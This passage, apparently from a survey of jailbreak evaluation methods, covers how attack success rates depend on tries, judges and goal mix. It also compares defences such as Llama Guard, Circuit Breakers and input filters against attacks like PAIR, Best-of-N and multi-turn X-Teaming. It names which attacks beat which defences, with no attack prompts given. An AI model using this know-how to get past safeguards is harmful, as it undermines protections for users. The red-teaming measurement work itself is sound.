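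The hardest test is a new attacker, given the same budget against the undefended model, the retrained model and a control trained on plain requests. None of these studies made that full comparison. Obidov and colleagues ran an adaptive attack only against the model trained on plain requests, so their results can't show whether training on attack examples would have helped against an adaptive attacker. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained new attackers only against the models that had learned from earlier attackers, not against the model trained on PAIR.

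## Attack success rates: what the number depends on

Two studies in the previous section tested the same training method on the same model, Qwen3-8B, and measured attack success rates of 4% and 30%. Both numbers can be correct, because an attack success rate also depends on the requests, the attacker, the number of tries and the judge.

### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a clinical trial estimates how well a drug would work in everyone who might take it. Three things fix that probability:

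- The success criteria define which replies count as harmful.
- The goal distribution describes what attackers ask for, and how often.
- The attack conditions cover the rest of the threat model, including the number of tries, and how the model is set up.

In practice, testers use a judge to approximate the success criteria and a list of requests to approximate the goal distribution. The attack success rate is usually calculated over goals rather than individual attacks, so testers also need a rule for combining several attempts at the same goal.

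Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Comparing three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would fail this requirement, however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, which means that each measured rate reflects the probability it stands for. A rate fails this requirement if the judge makes too many errors or the requests aren't harmful. Even a sound comparison of attack success rates doesn't measure over-refusal or cost.

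Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper by Huang and colleagues that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for GCG on the same Llama 2 model. The new attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. For each request, Huang and colleagues collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most harmful one for the judge. GCG got one reply per request. If a single reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time. The two success rates therefore measure different things, and the gap between them can't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using the many intermediate prompts it produces during its search.

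They also tested whether the settings themselves mattered by collecting 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are), but the rate for the best of 49 replies rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero, and a small chance per reply can add up to a large one over 49 tries.

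Unequal numbers of tries can also make a jailbreak look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 tries per request, but they tried the plain requests, without a jailbreak, only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times at a high temperature, the success rate was 83%, while most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%. The 5-point gap between 83% and 88% means little because the two studies used different judges, but most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage came from having more tries.

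### Repeated tries

If every try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 2% and k = 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. But a published rate of 2% is normally an average over requests of varying difficulty. The table shows four ways 100 requests could produce the same 2% average.

| Chance of success per try | Average for one try | Requests broken within 50 tries |
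|---|---|---|
| 2% for all 100 requests | 2% | 64% |
| 4% for 50 requests, 0% for the rest | 2% | 44% |
| 20% for 10 requests, 0% for the rest | 2% | 10% |
| 100% for 2 requests, 0% for the rest | 2% | 2% |

Extra tries add nothing if a request has already been broken or can't be broken at all. If the tries on each request are independent, 64% is therefore the highest possible result for a 2% average, and any variation in success rate between requests lowers it.

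Published results show the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten tries, which is fairly close, but 99% for 100 tries, which is far too high.

In Anthropic's July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5 operating a computer, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With the model's extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. If each attempt had an independent 0.54% chance of success, about nine scenarios would be expected to have at least one success. Instead, all the successes were in one scenario, where roughly one in 13 attempts succeeded, so the average doesn't match the success rate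 in any scenario.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how the average behaves over many tries. For any single request, the chance that every try fails is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Averaged over a whole set of requests, the failure rate often shrinks much more slowly, roughly as

F(k) ≈ C × k^(−b)

where F(k) is the share of requests still unbroken after k tries, and C and b are constants. The easy requests fall early, so after many tries F(k) depends almost entirely on the requests with a tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this power law appears only if the number of requests with a success probability near p is itself proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the jailbreak data they analysed. Every request could be broken within the available tries, so there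 was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

This pattern makes it possible to estimate the effect of a large budget from a smaller test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. They estimate b from n tries per request, then extrapolate to N tries with

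F(N) ≈ F(n) × (n/N)^b

They tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. Predictions for 1,000 tries, made from 100 tries, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. Putting each request's observed success rate into the independent-tries formula gave an average error of 12.04 points, because that method assigns zero chance of success to any request with no success in the first 100 tries. The estimate of b applies only to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge.

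The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Feng and colleagues compared ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, with Best-of-N, which keeps resending a request with random changes to its letters and capitalization. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had a higher success rate with one try, but Best-of-N had overtaken it by 15 tries.

| Attack | 200 tries | 1,000 tries | Implied b |
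|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 66.9% | 75.2% | 0.18 |
| Best-of-N | 83.3% | 92.6% | 0.51 |

With these values of b, each doubling of the number of tries breaks about 12% of the remaining requests for ADV-LLM and 30% for Best-of-N. A benchmark that allows one try would rank the two attacks in the wrong order for anyone worried about a persistent attacker.

### Attackers that learn between tries

These formulas assume that the attacker doesn't learn from earlier tries. One who does can do much better. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders. Its 21 scenarios include keeping a password secret and reviewing a paper that contains forged instructions. In each battle, the attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies,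 while the defender started afresh each round. Each defender faced 315 battles.

| Defender | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract gives a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds. No formula based on the first round alone could have predicted either set of results, because an observed rate of zero extrapolates to zero for any number of tries. The success rates were still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues stopped to save computation.

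To separate learning from repetition, one experiment compared an attacker that could see its own history with one that could not, giving each 15 tries. On three scenarios, the attacker with the history won 13 of 36 battles and the one without it won none. The sample is small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The attack success rate also depends on the defender's memory. With the same attacker instructions, it was 57% against a defender that started afresh each round and 31% against one that remembered the conversation, with 54 battles in each condition. An attacker who can open a new session after every failure therefore has an advantage that a test within one long conversation would miss.

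Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful series of attacks without letting the attacker adapt. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the model the attacks had originally broken, but only 12% of the time against the other two models. A model would thus look much safer on a static suite of these attacks if they had been developed on a different model.

The software around a model also affects the attack success rate. In a competition that Jain and colleagues ran, every team used the same open model, gpt-oss-20b, but wrote its own program for preparing prompts and handling replies. Attack success rates against the defending teams differed by up to 26.5 percentage points.

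### The choice of goals

An overall rate also depends on how many goals of each kind the test contains. Over all 21 scenarios, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well, but two scenarios in the same benchmark produced opposite rankings. Jain and colleagues repeated them with 60 new battles per defender:

| Scenario | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a password secret | 50% | 10% | 5% |
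| Ignore forged authority in a paper review | 0% | 2% | 43% |

Opus would rank last on a benchmark with many secret-keeping tasks, and Gemini would rank last on one with many forged approvals. Neither mix is the natural choice. A company that uses a model to review documents would learn more from the second row than from any overall average.

The effect of a defence also varies between goals. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's instructions telling it to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Successful attacks fell from 13 of 45 to none in the paper-review scenario but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario. A test with only one of these scenarios would have shown either a complete success or a complete failure.

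Some requests on the standard lists aren't harmful, which makes the measurement less valid. Chu and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks reported a success rate above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy prohibits political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category and found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, seven would be borderline, and two would clearly be allowed. A model that answers all ten may therefore be following the policy fairly well.

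### How judge errors change the rate

Let q be the true success rate. A judge's recall is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its false-positive rate f is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The expected reported rate is then

reported rate = recall × q + f × (1 − q)

A comparison of two systems can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge has 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate on the first system, and 76% recall and a 16% false-positive rate on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case where judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with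 other models.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 HarmBench replies, each labelled by three people. One judge was a classifier trained for this purpose, and the others were small chat models prompted to act as judges. The classifier had a precision of 0.835, meaning that 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful, and a recall of 0.974. The chat models had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so they missed 35% to 94% of the harmful replies.

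A reported rate can be corrected if both the precision and the recall are known. The number of harmful replies that a judge flags equals precision × all flagged replies. It also equals recall × all harmful replies. Setting the two equal and dividing by the total number of replies gives

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

Phi-3.5-mini, one of the chat models, flagged about 216 of the 596 replies as harmful, a reported rate of 36.2%. Its precision was 0.810 and its recall 0.648, so the true rate was 36.2% × 0.810 / 0.648, or 45.3%. This matches the roughly 270 replies that people had labelled harmful. The table shows the same calculation for all four judges, with reported rates worked out from Gao's figures.

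| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported rate | Corrected for precision only | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 52.9% | 44.1% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36.2% | 29.4% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8.4% | 7.9% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 45% |

Gao recommends reporting a rate corrected for precision alone. This works well for the classifier, which misses very little, but it moves the chat models' rates further from their true values. Gao acknowledges that the correction does not fix low recall.

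The last column agrees because the precision and recall come from the same replies as the reported rates. On new replies, the correction can fail even if the judge behaves exactly as before, because precision depends on how common harmful replies are. Suppose a defence cuts the true rate from 45% to 5%. The HarmBench classifier, with its recall of 97.4% and false-positive rate of about 16%, would then report about 20%. Multiplying by the old precision and dividing by recall would give 17%, more than three times the true rate. Rearranging the earlier equation avoids this problem:

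true rate = (reported rate − f) / (recall − f)

This gives 5%, but it still assumes that recall and f stay the same for the new model and attack. A careful tester would therefore have people label a sample of replies from each system being compared.

The wording around a harmful answer can also mislead judges. Gao took replies that the judges had correctly flagged and added harmless text, such as an opening refusal or a fictional frame, leaving the harmful content unchanged. With chat models as judges, at least one such addition changed the verdict for 57% to 100% of the replies, depending on the model, but with the classifier the figure was only 3.4%. A gradient attack using the classifier's own weights changed 21 of 30 verdicts. A defence that teaches a model to begin with an apology could therefore lower the reported attack success rate without making the answers safer.

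Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found an even larger effect from the choice of judge. Eight language models sorted the same 900 replies to jailbreaks into refusals, evasions, compliant answers and gibberish. The share they classed as compliant, which papers usually report as the attack success rate, ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. When Llama-3.1-8B judged 900 replies from a different target model, it classed none as compliant, yet it agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of the replies. Most of the replies were obvious refusals, so a judge could miss every successful attack and still agree with the reference judge often.

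The three smallest judges usually classed compliant answers as evasions. Bin Safi suggests they reacted to features such as fiction or disclaimers, which the instructions associated with evasion but jailbreaks also use to disguise harmful answers. Without these three judges, the highest rate on the first set of replies was only twice the lowest. No correction could fix Llama-3.1-8B's rate on the second set, because its recall was zero. But publishing its counts (720 refusals, 180 evasions and no compliant answers) would have shown that someone needed to read the evasions.

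### An audit of the hardest cases

In March 2026, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues published *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a much larger audit of judges with 6,642 human labels. They ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. The StrongREJECT judge screened the replies, and people rated only those it had flagged as harmful, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers checked 90 of the outside labellers' ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

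People rated 1,437 of the replies (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. The paper swaps the two percentages, but the counts are probably right, because it also reports that the number of replies falls as the rating rises. If so, nearly four out of five of StrongREJECT's positive verdicts in this sample were wrong.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless for every combination of model and attack. On average, the judges did little better than random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. On replies to plain requests, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. Changing how readily a judge flagged replies did not help much, and judges often agreed when they were all wrong.

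The same classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's test. Much of the difference could come from how Schwinn and colleagues chose their replies. Screening with StrongREJECT removed most of the easy refusals, and every harmless reply that remained was one StrongREJECT had wrongly judged harmful. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to difficult cases and understates how well judges do on ordinary test results. The screening also left out any harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed. The audit's correction multiplies each attack's reported rate by the judge's precision, which can only lower the rate, although counting missed successes would raise it.

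The correction still changed the ranking of the attacks. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction. It is especially vulnerable to judge errors because it makes so many tries, up to 10,000 per request in this audit. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

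This also casts some doubt on Best-of-N's lead over ADV-LLM in the tests by Feng and colleagues. Their formula counts a success whenever the judge flags a reply, so part of the rise in success rate from one try to 1,000 could come from false positives. Best-of-N led under both of their judges after 1,000 tries, but this is only modestly reassuring if judges tend to make the same mistakes. A human check of a sample of flagged replies from each attack, at small and large numbers of tries, would show how much of the lead is real.

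## Jailbreak defences compared under one protocol

Even an accurate attack success rate does not measure how many harmless requests a defence refuses. Suppose defence A lets through 5% of attacks and refuses 20% of harmless requests, while defence B lets through 10% and refuses 2%. The table shows the results for 10,000 requests, 100 of which are attacks.

| System | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
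|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 5 | 1,980 |
| Defence B | 10 | 198 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 9,900 |

The system that refuses everything ranks best of the three if attack success rate is the only measure. A stops 5 more attacks than B but refuses 1,782 more harmless requests, or about 356 for each extra attack stopped. A is therefore better than B only if a successful attack does more harm than 356 false refusals. Refusing everything would stop the 5 attacks that still succeed against A, but it would add 1,584 false refusals for each one.

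If a share p of all requests are attacks, and a defence lets through a share a of the attacks and refuses a share r of the harmless requests, the average cost per request is

cost = p × a × (cost of a successful attack) + (1 − p) × r × (cost of a false refusal)

The share of requests that are attacks matters as much as the harm from a successful attack and from a false refusal. If half of all requests were attacks, defence A would be the better choice whenever a successful attack did more than 3.6 times as much harm as a false refusal.

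People who disagree about how bad false refusals are relative to missed attacks can still compare the defences at the same false-refusal rate. Many filters give each request a score and refuse those above a threshold. A tester can adjust A's threshold until A, like B, refuses 2% of a sample of harmless requests, then attack it again. If A now lets through 15% of attacks, B is better at that false-refusal rate, and if A lets through 7%, A is better. The order may reverse at another false-refusal rate, so the tester should choose one that users would accept. A defence made of written instructions has no threshold, so the tester would need to write several versions, some stricter than others.

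### Attackers and ordinary users

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, measured successful attacks and false refusals on separate sets of prompts. They work at Lakera, which sells software to protect AI applications from such attacks and so has a commercial interest in how people evaluate defences. Their data come from an online game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. A player succeeds by entering the right password, so no judge has to decide whether an attack worked. In late 2024 the team randomised the model, the task and the order of the main defences, and collected 279,675 prompts.

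Everyone who plays the game is an attacker. To measure the effect on ordinary users, the team used 1,000 general chatbot prompts and 60 harmless prompts that they wrote to set off the defences, such as a question about how passkeys differ from passwords. They combine the two measurements as

V = (1 − λ) × Q + λ × R

where Q is the share of attackers who fail, R is the share of ordinary sessions without a refusal, and λ is the weight given to ordinary users. The table shows three defences on GPT-4o-mini as a general chatbot.

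| Defence | Attackers who failed | General prompts refused | Borderline prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for forbidden words | 66% | 2.4% | 23.7% |
| Second model checks each exchange | 56% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Long system prompt | 88% | 0.1% | 11.9% |

With λ = 0.5, the word search scores higher than the second model if users send general prompts (0.82 against 0.78), but lower if they send borderline ones (0.71 against 0.77). The better choice between the two therefore depends on whether a company's customers often ask about passwords. The long system prompt scores highest in both cases, but Pfister and colleagues found that system prompts also shortened and changed answers that the model did not refuse, and R does not measure this effect. They also put more work into this prompt than into the second model's instructions, and they warn against general conclusions about which type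 of defence is best.

The choice of users matters even more for a defence that locks people out. Ending a session after three flagged prompts stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the defences. On GPT-4o-mini, the combined defence wrongly flags 2.2% of general prompts and 32.2% of borderline ones. If these errors are independent, this three-flag rule would lock out about 0.1% of people who send ten general prompts and 67% of those who send ten borderline ones.

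### Five defences on two models

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, ran 13 attacks on ten models, using 200 HarmBench goals and more than 48,000 attempts. Their framework, Security Cube, rates attacks, defences and judges on several measures each. They tested five defences, one at a time, on two of the models:

- Hidden State Guard looks for signs of an attack in the model's internal activations and blocks the prompt before the model answers.
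- Circuit Breakers fine-tunes the model.
- Llama Guard is a separate classifier that checks the prompt.
- SelfReminder adds safety instructions to the system prompt.
- Aligner uses a second model to rewrite the answer.

Each defence's score is the relative fall in the attack success rate, so a fall from 80% to 20% scores 75%. The table shows each defence's average score over the 13 attacks and the extra computation it needs.

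| Defence | Reduction, Mistral 7B | Reduction, Llama 3 8B | Extra tokens | Extra memory | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 92% | 298 | 5.9 GB | 3.2 s |
| Circuit Breakers | 71% | 77% | 0 | 0 | 0.2 s |
| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 636 | 15.3 GB | 0.8 s |
| Aligner | 45% | 39% | 2,279 | 5.9 GB | 29.7 s |
| SelfReminder | 31% | 91% | 87 | 0 | 1.4 s |

SelfReminder ranks last on Mistral but nearly matches the top defence on Llama, where it needs no extra memory and adds less than half as much time. Xu, Hu and colleagues suggest that its performance depends on how much safety training the model already has. Circuit Breakers adds almost no overhead when the model runs, although the table leaves out the computation needed for fine-tuning.

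The averages also hide differences between attacks. On Mistral, Hidden State Guard reduced the success of ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, by only 32%. Aligner, which ranks fourth on average for that model, reduced it by 65%.

The team measured utility with logic and mathematics problems and questions about American football. The filters and SelfReminder had little effect on accuracy, while Aligner lowered it because its rewriting sometimes made correct answers wrong. None of these tasks resembles a dangerous request, so the study can't show whether Hidden State Guard achieves its lead by refusing harmless requests more often.

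The published stability scores for attacks are hard to interpret on their own because they are standard deviations over ten attempts at the same question. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is zero both for an attack that always works and for one that never does. ReNeLLM, which disguises a request as another task, had the highest average success rate (66.6%) but the worst stability score (0.44). DrAttack succeeded only 25.6% of the time but looks much more stable, at 0.12.

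The transfer ratio divides an attack's success rate on a new model by its rate on the model it was developed for, so a high ratio can mean that the attack did badly on the original model. DrAttack had the highest ratio, 2.62, but only 11.4% of its prompts worked on the new models, compared with 43.4% for LLM-Adaptive, which had a ratio of 0.46.

The study rates automated judges of jailbreak success by how closely they agree with people and how fast they run. A panel of AI agents came within 0.34 percentage points of the success rate that people measured. Llama Guard was off by 8.33 points but ran 47 times faster than the panel.

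### Equal budgets and combined defences

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, and also combined the defences. They considered only attackers who send a single message and see nothing but the reply. The study has four steps:

1. Sort the attacks into five groups and give every attack in a group the same number of queries per goal, from 5 to 80 depending on the group. Select five effective attacks.
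2. Measure how each defence, alone or combined with others of its type, affects answers to ordinary instructions. Keep the four best of each type and size of combination.
3. Run the five attacks against the defences that remain, with the same budgets as before.
4. Combine defences of different types, and repeat the utility and attack tests.

Plain harmful requests received the same budgets as the attacks. On Vicuna, an older open model, repeating a plain request up to 80 times worked for 98 of 100 goals, while the four attacks with the same budget worked for 70 to 91. On GPT-4o, plain requests worked for 11 goals and the ReNeLLM attack for 87.

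Utility here is a score from AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model. Among the four single input filters that passed the utility screen, WildGuard reduced attack success the most (79.9%) but also lowered utility the most (9.6%). Prompt Guard 2 reduced attack success by 54.0% and utility by only 0.8%. The choice between these two depends on how much utility one is willing to lose for more protection. Prompt Guard 2 did better on both measures than a filter that looks for unusual text, which reduced attack success by 19.2% and utility by 8.9% and uses a model about 80 times as large.

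Luo and Han recommend three combinations of defences, one each for security, utility and low memory use. The first uses two input filters, a safety reminder and three output filters. The second uses two input filters and two output filters, and the third uses only Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard. Luo and Han tested all three on two newer models with 200 HarmBench goals. They also counted how many of the 250 harmless XSTest requests each combination refused, compared with none for the undefended models.

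| Model | Combination | Average reduction in attack success | Change in utility | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | security | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | utility | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | low memory | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | security | 96.3% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | utility | 96.1% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
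| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | low memory | 84.8% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

The low-memory combination has the worst utility score on both models but by far the fewest false refusals. On Gemini, the three combinations rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Luo and Han argue that the refused XSTest requests are extreme cases and that refusing them doesn't make the system seem less useful, because the utility scores stay high. But those scores come from ordinary instructions, so they are weak evidence of how useful the system is to people who often make borderline requests.

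The average reduction can also be misleading. Across 1,000 attack-goal pairs on GPT-5.4-mini (five attacks on 200 goals), the utility combination allowed 3 successes and the low-memory one 44, yet their average reductions differ by only 2 percentage points. This is because one attack, DSN, worked on just 4 goals without a defence. A single remaining success therefore lowers the reduction for DSN to 75%, which counts as much in the average as the results for much more dangerous attacks. On Gemini, the low-memory combination still let ReNeLLM succeed on 57% of goals. An attacker who picks the best of the five attacks would succeed on 16.5% of goals against the security combination and 13.0% against the utility one, which reverses their ranking by average reduction.

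Extra time per answer is a similarly flawed measure, because a system that refused everything would look very fast. The security combination added 2.16 seconds per answer and the utility combination added 0.48, while the low-memory combination slightly reduced the time, probably because refusing takes less time than answering.

### Baselines for a claim of improvement

To support a claim that a new defence is an improvement, its designers need to compare it with at least four alternatives on the same base model, and report false refusals for each:

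- No defence, with the same attacker and the same number of tries. This shows how many attacks there were to stop and whether the defence makes anything worse.
- A trivial defence, such as a short safety reminder or refusing requests at random. A system that randomly refuses 20% of requests also stops 20% of single attack attempts, so a defence with that false-refusal rate has to do much better.
- An older method, tuned with as much effort as the new one. Without this, extra tuning can look like a better idea, as it did when researchers compared image defences with PGD training that lacked early stopping.
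- The strongest recent methods. The five defences that Xu, Hu and colleagues tested all date from 2023 or 2024, although their own survey lists newer ones. Outdated baselines were also common in research on backdoors.

*SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that a defence can raise the average success rate of attacks. Nine attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 23.7% of the time on average with no defence and 30.3% with SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in a prompt. SmoothLLM lowered the success rate of GCG, whose strings of odd text are easy to disrupt, from 13% to 2%. But the success rate of one multi-turn attack rose from 22.7% to 89.3%, which accounts for the whole increase in the average.

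Security and utility also have to be measured on the same base model. In its main comparison, CASCADE measured security on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 but utility on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Its final test measured both on the same models, but only for the three recommended combinations, so it can't show whether they beat a single good filter on those models.

### How the attacks and settings affect the ranking

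Luo and Han chose their five attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. On Vicuna, Prompt Guard 2 cut one attack's success rate from 100% to zero, but the success rate of another attack, ReNeLLM, rose from 91% to 94%. Prompt Guard 2 may have learned to recognise the wording of some well-known attacks, and an attacker could change that wording. Xu, Hu and colleagues included attacks that revise their prompts after a failure, but kept the settings from the original papers rather than adapting the attacks to each defence. Circuit Breakers ranks second on Mistral in their study, yet Nasr and colleagues had already broken it with a success rate of 100%.

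Adding stronger attacks can change which defence looks best. In tests by Wang, Ji and colleagues, GuardReasoner, a model that reasons about each prompt before deciding whether to block it, had the lowest average attack success rate, 13.5%. But X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and adapt a conversation, succeeded 92% of the time against GuardReasoner and 91% with no defence. GradientCuff had a slightly higher average, 14.8%, but X-Teaming succeeded 64% of the time against it. CASCADE leaves out attacks that take more than one message, so its reductions of 90% or more don't apply to them.

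Equal query budgets make attacks easier to compare, but they favour those that need few queries per run. One run of ReNeLLM takes 20 queries and one run of GPTFuzzer takes 80, so a budget of 80 queries gave ReNeLLM four runs and GPTFuzzer one. Averaged over six models, a single run succeeded 48% of the time for ReNeLLM and 49% for GPTFuzzer, but four runs raised ReNeLLM's success rate to 76%. The comparison is fair if queries are the attacker's main expense or if each one risks detection. It ignores the work of preparing an attack on another model, which can be much greater.

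Xu, Hu and colleagues did not equalise token use across attacks. On Llama 3 8B, a simple attack that disguises requests as code used 889 tokens per goal and succeeded 57.5% of the time, while LLM-Adaptive used 444,005 tokens and succeeded 97% of the time. A limit of a few thousand tokens per goal would have excluded LLM-Adaptive, but without a limit, success rates alone don't show how few tokens the code attack needs. Plotting success rate against token use for each attack and defence would show both LLM-Adaptive's higher success rate and the code attack's lower token use.

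Some defences were also tested at a disadvantage. Luo and Han used RPO's published instruction without retuning it for the models they tested. It reduced attack success by only 2.2%, but it also reduced utility by 16.3%. This is a fair estimate of what someone would get by copying the published text, but a poor guide to how well RPO could work after tuning on the model it has to protect.

Defences with the same name can produce different results even on the same base model. On Llama 3 8B, Llama Guard reduced attack success by 58% on average in the study by Xu, Hu and colleagues, but by only about 4% as an input filter in the study by Wang, Ji and colleagues. The attacks differed, and perhaps also the version of Llama Guard. *PandaGuard* (2025), which covers 19 attacks, 12 defences and 49 models, still found trade-offs between safety, cost and performance.

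## Frontier models in 2026: the same systems under different tests

Test results for commercial models conflict as much as those for defences do. In 2026 one researcher got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to produce hundreds of harmful answers, while a team ran 1,500 attacks on the same model and reported that its safeguards held.

The harmful answers come from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). Franco attacked Fable 5 and two other Claude models with HackAgent, AI4I's open-source toolkit. The other team, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), works at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and includes Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine, who also worked on the KataGo attacks. Their *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break each model reliably.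 Two wider rankings are Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and the Safety Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis describes in *Toward a safer future* (2026).

| Test | Attacks | Harms | Reported number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco | Tree search, repeated rewriting, one-shot persuasion, fixed disguises | Ten categories, from hate speech to malware | Share of attempts that succeed |
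| Timm and colleagues | 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks | Cost of finding an attack that works on at least 75% of a domain's requests |
| Gray Swan | Private jailbreaks of one or several messages | Chemical and biological weapons (in two of its 17 benchmarks) | Chance of success in one attempt |
| Artificial Analysis | Public test sets and common adversarial techniques | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm, child safety | Harmful requests refused, combined with harmless requests answered |

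### Four kinds of attack on three Claude models

Franco used 7,826 harmful requests, with an uncensored open-weight model as the attacker. The tree-search attack was TAP, which Google also used against Gemini, and it ran for up to three rounds of revision. PAIR had up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel runs. The persuasion attack reframed each request once, without feedback. The static attacks applied six fixed disguises, such as encodings, split-up text and role-play.

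A scoring model flags apparent successes during the attack. Five models from five companies then judge each flagged reply, which counts as a success only if at least four rate it harmful. The table shows attack success rates, with a dash for attacks Franco did not run.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (some harms only) | 7.66% | 4.70% | – |
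| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |
| Average of tree search and persuasion | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The static disguises succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 of 46,956 on Fable 5. Both models would have looked almost unbreakable on a benchmark made up of these attacks, and most of the difference between them would not have shown.

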